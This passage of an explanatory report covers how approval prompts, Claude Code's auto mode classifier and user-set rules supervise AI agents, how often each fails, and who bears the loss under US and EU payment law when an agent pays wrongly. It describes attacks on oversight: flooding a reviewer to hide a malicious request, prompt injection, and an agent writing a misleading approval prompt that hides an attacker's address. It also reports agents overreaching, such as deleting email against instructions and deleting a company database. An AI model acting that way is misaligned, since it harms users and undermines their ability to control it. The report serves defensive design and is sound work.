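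Someone who tires of prompts is also easier to attack. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after too many requests, and found that asking about every action let more danger through than asking about fewer. An attacker could flood such a reviewer with routine requests and hide a malicious one among them. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, also simulated flooding, and it sometimes succeeded even when every prompt was accurate. Neither simulation involved real people, and Turan's result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulations therefore show how flooding could work, but not how often it would.

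### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had chosen another setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, which extends automated review to people who aren't programmers.

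Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the coding version handles each action:

1. It allows tools that only read or search, along with anything that a narrow rule of the user's permits. It ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse those later.
3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and changes to files outside the project, to a classifier. This is a language model that first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking.
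4. If the quick answer is to block, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier checks whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer system. The agent finds several jobs, picks the one with the closest name and tries to delete it. Auto mode blocks the deletion because the user never named that job, which might belong to someone else.

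Anthropic also limits the classifier's input to the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, leaving out the agent's explanations and the contents of web pages and files. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly. This reasonably addresses the worry that one attack could fool both models. However, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one it made up. A separate check scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about text that looks like an attack.

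### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its own staff, real cases where an agent had overreached, and artificial attempts to leak data.

| Error | Quick answer alone | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed an overreaching action (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed a data leak (1,000 artificial attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

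The step-by-step reasoning removes nearly all of auto mode's needless blocks but lets through more than twice as much overreach. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 percent.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This supports Wang and colleagues' argument, because the classifier was wrong about what the user wanted, which the user could have clarified.

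However, the user would have to read the prompt. Anthropic gave auto mode the same dangerous commands that its 1,053 testers had seen, and auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only six that it allowed. Blocking every command that either the testers or auto mode rejected would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

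The company's other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But people had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The test in which none of 720 prompt injections succeeded is also little evidence that auto mode helps, because only 0.09 percent succeeded against the company's latest models without it.

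Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. Yan cites an independent stress test in which automated permission systems, including auto mode, missed some actions that went too far when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode is better than careful reading, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

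All of these figures come from coding. Anthropic's posts give no error rate for paying invoices or answering clients, so someone who uses auto mode to review that work doesn't know how many unwanted actions it will miss.

### Yan's experiment

Yan compared approval prompts, automated review and rules that people set in advance, using everyday tasks and people from outside the software industry. Each of the 113 participants, all living in the United States, supervised a simulated assistant through one day. The assistant sorted out an inbox and calendar, got its user to the airport and finished the plans for a trip. Of the 18 actions it proposed, the day's tasks required 11 and the other seven were overreach.

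Each participant used one of three designs:

- With per-action approval, 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- With automated review, 44 people decided only what a model passed on to them. The model had judged each action before the study, allowing eight and passing on ten.
- With their own rules, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

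All the prompts described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

People's own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review, after adjustment for differences between the actions and the order in which people saw them. Only the gap with per-action approval remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Required actions mostly went ahead under all three designs.

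The reviewing model in Yan's experiment couldn't block anything itself, so the 53.9 percent consists entirely of participants' own refusals. The model passed all seven overreach actions to them and spared them eight prompts. Yan didn't test a design like Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks actions without asking.

Participants' own rules did badly mostly because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision for later. They set 16 to "never" and ten to "allow". The rules covered 245 overreach actions, seven for each of the 35 people. "Never" blocked 31 of these and "allow" let 15 through. "Ask" sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. Those approvals accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

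They also approved overreach more readily than people using the other designs.

| Overreach action | Approved, per-action approval | Approved, automated review | Approved when asked, own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
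| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People who had chosen "never" didn't get these prompts, so those who did may have been more relaxed about the actions. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because even counting the actions that a rule had blocked, 60 percent of overreaching actions ran when people set their own rules, compared with 40 percent when they were asked to approve each action. People who had set rules may have assumed that any action they were asked about had already passed some sort of test, but Yan's data can't show why they approved more.

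Before the simulated day, participants said how an assistant should handle several kinds of action. When participants with their own rules later got a prompt for an overreach action to which they had answered "never", they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

Choosing "ask" was still understandable because the categories were broad and "never" rules also blocked 11 required actions. For example, a person who refuses all spending can't get a ride to the airport. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" wouldn't have blocked any required actions in that category, but 23 of the 35 still chose "ask" because they couldn't have known what the assistant would propose. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a design protects them.

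Approval fatigue doesn't explain these results, because the people who saw the most prompts, 18 each, also blocked the most overreach. A session of about 11 minutes is probably too short for fatigue to set in, and a simulated day can't show how the same people would answer their five-hundredth prompt.

The study also can't show what people would do with their own money and messages. They might be more careful, or more hurried if they had a real flight to catch. Yan counted any action that the day's tasks didn't require as overreach, but some people may have been glad of a $12 insurance policy, and nearly all of them accepted the call to the airport. None of the seven actions came from an attacker. A higher blocking rate therefore means that people kept the assistant closer to its instructions, not necessarily that they avoided harm.

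Yan assigned most participants at random but later recruited extra people only for the group with their own rules. Excluding these extra people gave a similar result. The designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show whether more specific rules, such as allowing messages to a roommate but refusing public posts, would have worked better.

Yan's participants refused 40 to 60 percent of overreaching requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The people, the tasks and the number of prompts all differed, so the exact reason for the gap is unknown. Part of it is probably that "read your private messages" is much easier to judge than a line of code.

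### When a prompt helps

Approval prompts are more likely to help if the user rarely sees them. The designer could get about 14 prompts a day if her agent asked about every action, but she would get ten a month if it asked only about payments. Nobody has established how many prompts a person can read properly, and the number surely depends on the person and the work, but ten a month seems manageable.

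The approval prompt also has to show what the action will actually do. Kodathala and colleagues describe an agent that emails a report to its user's boss and secretly copies in an attacker. If the agent writes the prompt, it can leave out the attacker's address. The researchers asked 15 language models to decide whether to approve the email. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, but all 15 refused when other software generated the prompt from the email itself. The study didn't test people, but they couldn't object to a recipient the prompt didn't show them either.

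The agent must then do exactly what the user approved. Kodathala and colleagues found that in four of the eight agent frameworks they could check, the action could change after approval. European rules for online payments address this by tying each authentication code to one amount and one payee. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid.

The developers' survey also suggests that people review actions more closely when they have something concrete to check. Those who inspected diffs, which show line by line what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review, though they may simply be more careful people.

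A prompt is most useful before an action that nobody can reverse. Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS, which can undo an agent's changes to files, so the user can decide once, after seeing what happened, instead of guessing dozens of times beforehand. They would keep prompts for what the system can't undo, such as reading a password. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

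A review at the end of a task comes too late to stop a payment or a message. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 people preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than only at the end. Salerno and colleagues also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, not only a single action. Otherwise, someone who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may be asked a minute later to approve a different command that would delete it.

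They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired. An agent that stops asking about payments because its user approved the last 20 may be relying on approvals the user gave without reading the prompts.

The designer has fewer decisions to leave open than most of Yan's participants did, because she knows what the job requires.

| Action | Her rule |
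|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox, save drafts and file invoices | Allow |
| Pay an invoice from a supplier she has used before | Ask |
| Pay a new supplier | Never; she does this herself |
| Send or delete email | Never |

She enforces the last rule by withholding the permission, so she never sees a prompt that she might approve in a hurry. The payment prompts provide the supervision that Meta's Rule of Two requires, and if she approves a fake invoice anyway, the $1,500 cap on her card still limits the loss. She can leave automated review on as an extra check, but she doesn't give the agent more access because of it.

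Before approving a payment, she opens the invoice and compares the payee and the amount with those in the prompt. She also records every payment she refuses because the agent got it wrong. These mistakes cost her nothing, but they count as errors in her three-month trial because leaving them out would make the agent look more accurate than it is.

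## Who bears the loss when an agent spends or transfers money

Suppose the designer doesn't notice that her agent has confused two suppliers with similar names, and it pays $900 to the wrong one, which refuses to return the money. She may lose the full $900 or nothing, depending on how the agent paid and whether someone else has to refund her.

The personal tests seldom cover who bears the loss. Someone who asks "could I live with losing $900?" is thinking of the full payment, but they would lose only the part that isn't refunded. In the United States, the refund depends mainly on two federal regulations, Regulation Z for credit cards and Regulation E for debit cards and electronic transfers. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes official comments on both.

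### Credit cards

Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, part of Regulation Z, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a card. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. Apparent authority means the cardholder's own behaviour led others to believe the person had permission. Whether someone had authority usually depends on state law, so the answer can vary by state.

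If a stranger without authority orders something online using only the card's details, the cardholder owes nothing. The $50 limit also applies to business cards, so it would cover a card the designer uses for work.

If a cardholder gives a card to a relative or co-worker and lets them buy things, the cardholder is liable even for purchases they weren't given permission to make. The cardholder remains liable until they tell the card issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

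### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E's limits on a customer's liability depend on how quickly the customer reports a problem. According to *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* in the eCFR, an unofficial but regularly updated online copy of the federal regulations, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it owes at most $50. A customer who takes longer owes up to $500. If an unauthorised transfer appears on a statement and the customer doesn't report it within 60 days, there is no limit on liability for later transfers that a report would have prevented.

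How much a customer owes also depends on when each theft happens. In an example from the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, a customer learns on Monday that her card has been stolen but doesn't report it until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she owes $500. If the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she owes only $150, because she is liable for at most $50 of what is taken in the first two business days.

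The law protects a customer who is careless with a PIN better than one who deliberately shares it with a helper. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise these limits on the customer's liability. But the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* excludes from this protection transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave the card, code or other means of access. If that person exceeds the permission, the customer is "fully liable" until they tell the bank to stop accepting the person's transfers.

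Regulation E also covers only accounts set up mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If the designer's $18,000 is in a business account, none of these limits apply. She could have missed this even after writing a threat model, because the agent and its permissions would be the same for either type of account.

In Europe, liability depends more on whether the customer consented and how careful they were. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer agreed to it. A payer normally bears at most €50 of the loss when someone misuses a lost or stolen card or login, but bears all of it if they were grossly negligent in protecting their security details. British rules are similar, with a limit of £35. A European designer could argue that she never agreed to pay this supplier $900. Her bank could reply that giving an agent her password was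 grossly negligent. Under Regulation E, an American bank couldn't use that negligence to increase her liability.

### What the law leaves open about agents

The American rules are clear about a human helper who overspends, but less clear about software, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither.

The designer's claim looks weak if the agent made an ordinary mistake. A bank could argue that the agent is only a tool, so she made the payment herself. It could also argue that she gave her login to the company running the agent, which counts as a person because it is an organisation. Either argument would defeat her claim. If she replied that the agent can't be a helper because it isn't a person, she would undermine her claim, since a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer initiated it.

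Nobody has settled who bears the loss, so customers still have some chance of a refund. Courts have yet to apply the ordinary law of agency to AI systems, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (January 2026) found that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents in consumer payments. The association represents banks, which would gain from a rule that made customers pay, yet it says only that customers "may" be liable for their agents' mistakes. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* goes further, saying banks wouldn't have to refund customers.

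The law is clearer about stolen credentials. In an example from the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a customer shares account details with a company other than the bank, and a thief hacks that company and uses the details to take money. That transfer is unauthorised, so Regulation E limits the customer's loss. By the same reasoning, it should also limit the designer's loss if a thief steals her login from the agent's company and uses it to take money from her personal account.

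Prompt injection is harder to classify. The CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing a password and then uses it. In a prompt injection, the fraudster tricks the agent and never needs the password. The designer could say that the fraudster initiated the payment, while her bank could say that the agent did, using access she had given it.

An approval prompt could weaken her legal position, because if she approves a fake invoice herself, she can hardly claim that she didn't authorize the payment. Prompts are still worth keeping on because they let her refuse a bad payment before any money is sent, but the legal risk is another reason to read them before approving.

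### New terms at American banks

In October 2026, several large banks announced that they were restricting outside agents. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* and the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) show that the banks' measures differ. Some of the banks also changed their terms over the following weeks.

| Bank | Access for outside agents | Responsibility for an agent's errors |
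|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents may not log in as the customer, but may read some data through approved services | New terms place the risk on customers who let an agent in anyway |
| Citi | Agents may not log in or make transactions, but may read some data through approved services | New terms make customers responsible |
| Wells Fargo | No general ban, but the bank may block particular tools | New terms treat an agent's requests as the customer's own |
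| Bank of America | Restricted while it works on rules for liability | Has warned customers that they could be liable |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocked from its platforms | No change reported |

Read-only access usually works through an "open banking" service, which shares balances and transactions with the customer's permission but can't move money. This access can still expose private information, as Shane Mac found when a bot posted his finances in his company's Slack.

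The reports behind these restrictions didn't show widespread losses. On 22 October, the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources at banks, reported that some agents had contacted bank call centres or appeared to act without their users' instructions. A source at Morgan Stanley said the bank hadn't seen rogue agents on its own systems, according to IBTimes UK. The brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking only 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money, according to the National Law Review. Few people may use such agents yet, so the lack of reported losses is only weak evidence that the agents are safe.

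Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announces that from 24 November, requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". According to the National Law Review, the agreement's new section also says that customers use agents at their own risk and that the bank has no duty to monitor them.

Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people acting on a customer's behalf. Under the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), customers authorise all actions their representatives take, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. The November terms apply much the same rule to software that may misread an invoice or follow instructions in a stranger's email.

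The changes also require more paperwork. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on them, says customers must withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof and show it if asked. They remain liable until they have told the bank. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said that customers can give and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when it happens, which is a fair reason to require notice. But Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop and it continues anyway. This is a realistic problem, since Summer Yue's agent had been deleting her email despite her instructions.

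Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, described the purpose of such terms as a "liability transfer", according to Durva More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. More dates Chase's new agreement to 27 October, but the National Law Review gives 1 January 2027, so customers should check which version applies to them.

Citi's terms hold customers responsible even if someone hacks their AI agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. PNC and Citizens have adopted similar terms. Customers who use Citi's own AI tools take on no extra liability, so the same mistake could cost them more with an outside company's agent.

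A bank can't remove a federal right by contract, and the CFPB says an agreement that imposes more liability than Regulation E allows violates the law. Given the CFPB's example of the hacked company, a term that makes customers pay after a hack looks hard to enforce for a personal account. A term about an agent's own mistakes is more likely to hold, because the customer may have given the agent authority. Even an unenforceable term can cost customers money if reading it stops them from asking for a refund.

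### Whether banks should refuse agents

The banks' best argument is that when a customer shares a password with an agent, the bank can't tell whether the agent, the customer or a thief is logging in. Dimon also worries about how many rogue agents there could be. Business Today quotes him as saying, "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them."

The banks also have money at stake. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest. The National Law Review reports average interest of about 0.1 percent on checking accounts, against 3.3 to 5 percent elsewhere. The designer's $18,000 would earn $18 a year at the lower rate and at least $594 elsewhere. By one estimate, such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. The security argument may still be right, but the potential loss is a reason to doubt that banks will hurry to build a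 safer way for agents to access accounts.

The technology investor David Sacks replied that most of the activity Axios described was customers sharing their logins with agents, not cyberattacks. As quoted by Blaze Media (2026), he wants banks to support agents that act for customers, with customers able to grant, limit and withdraw the agents' access. He accepts read-only access as a sensible first step and says full access with a customer's own login needs caution.

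Sacks and the banks therefore agree about much of the present danger, but differ mainly on whether banks should let agents pay at all. Some banks are moving towards a compromise. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI companies to make sure a person authorises any money leaving an account.

Sacks has the better long-term proposal, because a bank that gives each agent its own credential can enforce a spending limit and cut off one agent without locking out the customer. Refusing agents makes sense as a temporary measure, since a customer can't set a spending limit for an agent the bank can't identify, but it doesn't stop customers from secretly sharing their passwords.

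Neither position settles who pays when an agent makes a mistake while staying within its limits. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor quoted by Realtid, says consumers approve a goal, not every click. But under the new bank terms, approving the goal counts as approving each payment.

### American Express's protection

According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. This protection goes beyond Regulation Z, which leaves a cardholder liable when an authorised helper makes a bad purchase.

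Kiplinger doesn't give the conditions. A promise about purchases might not cover a supplier's invoice, or it might apply only to certain agents. The designer would need to check the card's terms to see whether her agent qualifies and whether approving a payment herself would cancel the protection. Sacks also praises American Express for its connection to Meta's Muse, but an easy way to limit an agent's access doesn't guarantee a refund for its mistakes.

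### The $900 payment compared

The designer's loss depends on how the payment was made and why it went wrong. The amounts below assume that her bank account is personal, a single payment caused the whole loss, and her card issuer offers no special protection.

| What went wrong | Credit card | Debit card | Bank transfer with a shared password |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong supplier | Probably $900, unless a dispute succeeds | Probably $900, unless a dispute succeeds | Probably $900 |
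| A fake invoice fools the agent | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| A thief steals the login or card details from the agent's company and uses them | $0 for an online purchase | Up to $50 if she reports the theft in time, or $500 if she is late | Up to $50 or $500, though the bank's terms may say $900 |

A credit card is the best of the three for her, though it may not protect her from the agent's own mistake. The $900 first appears on a bill, so her rent money stays in the bank while she disputes the charge. She can also argue that the supplier gave her nothing for the money, whether or not the agent had authority. The major card networks let banks reverse some payments through a process called a chargeback, according to the Consumer Bankers Association, and they promise cardholders no liability for unauthorised payments. But a merchant can defend a charge by showing that the customer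 authorised it, and a signed payment mandate might help either side prove what she allowed.

Debit card payments can also qualify for a chargeback, but by then the money has already left the payer's account. For a small business with little spare cash, a refund in three weeks may come too late to pay a bill due tomorrow.

A bank transfer made with a shared password is the worst choice for the account holder. She would probably have to persuade the supplier to return the money, and the password exposes the rest of her account. Letting the agent log in would also break the bank's rules at Chase or Citi.

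If the designer's account is a business account, Regulation E doesn't protect her debit card or the transfer, even after a theft. The credit card would still have its $50 liability limit, so she makes her new capped card a credit card. The cap limits what she could lose if the issuer refuses a refund.

An agent that can choose how to pay might undo this decision. Banks including NatWest and Bank of America warn that shopping agents could steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection, according to ConsumerAffairs. The Consumer Bankers Association has a similar concern about new payment systems outside the card networks, including some that use cryptocurrency. The designer gives her agent only one way to pay.

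When something goes wrong, she also needs to tell the card issuer, because telling the agent to stop doesn't end her liability to the issuer. Suppose the agent makes the $900 mistake on Monday and she tells it to stop, but it pays another $300 on Wednesday. If she had told the issuer on Tuesday that the agent could no longer use the card, the $300 should have counted as unauthorised. Cancelling the card would be safer still, because the issuer could then refuse the payment.

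ConsumerAffairs recommends keeping the instructions, spending limits and approvals along with the receipts. These records can help show whether a payment was a mistake, a fraud or something the cardholder approved, though they can't make an agent's mistake count as theft. The cardholder should report what happened accurately, including that she gave the agent the card.

Shops may have their own rules. Target treats purchases through an AI agent as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). So a shopper whose agent buys the wrong thing may do better to return it under the shop's ordinary returns policy than to claim the purchase was unauthorised.

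### Losses that no refund covers

Regulations Z and E cover payments, but if the agent sends a client's contract to a stranger, there is no charge for a bank to reverse. The designer could lose the client and owe them compensation, which might not repair the harm if a competitor had already read the contract.

An ordinary payment error can also hurt people other than the agent's user. If the $900 was meant for a small printing firm, the firm may miss its own rent while the designer argues with her card issuer. A refund would go to her and would not compensate the firm for the delay. When Jer Crane's agent deleted his company's database, the deletion also affected people who arrived to collect rental cars, though they had no part in his decision to use the agent.

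The designer would have to ask her clients before giving the agent access to their letters, because part of the risk is theirs.
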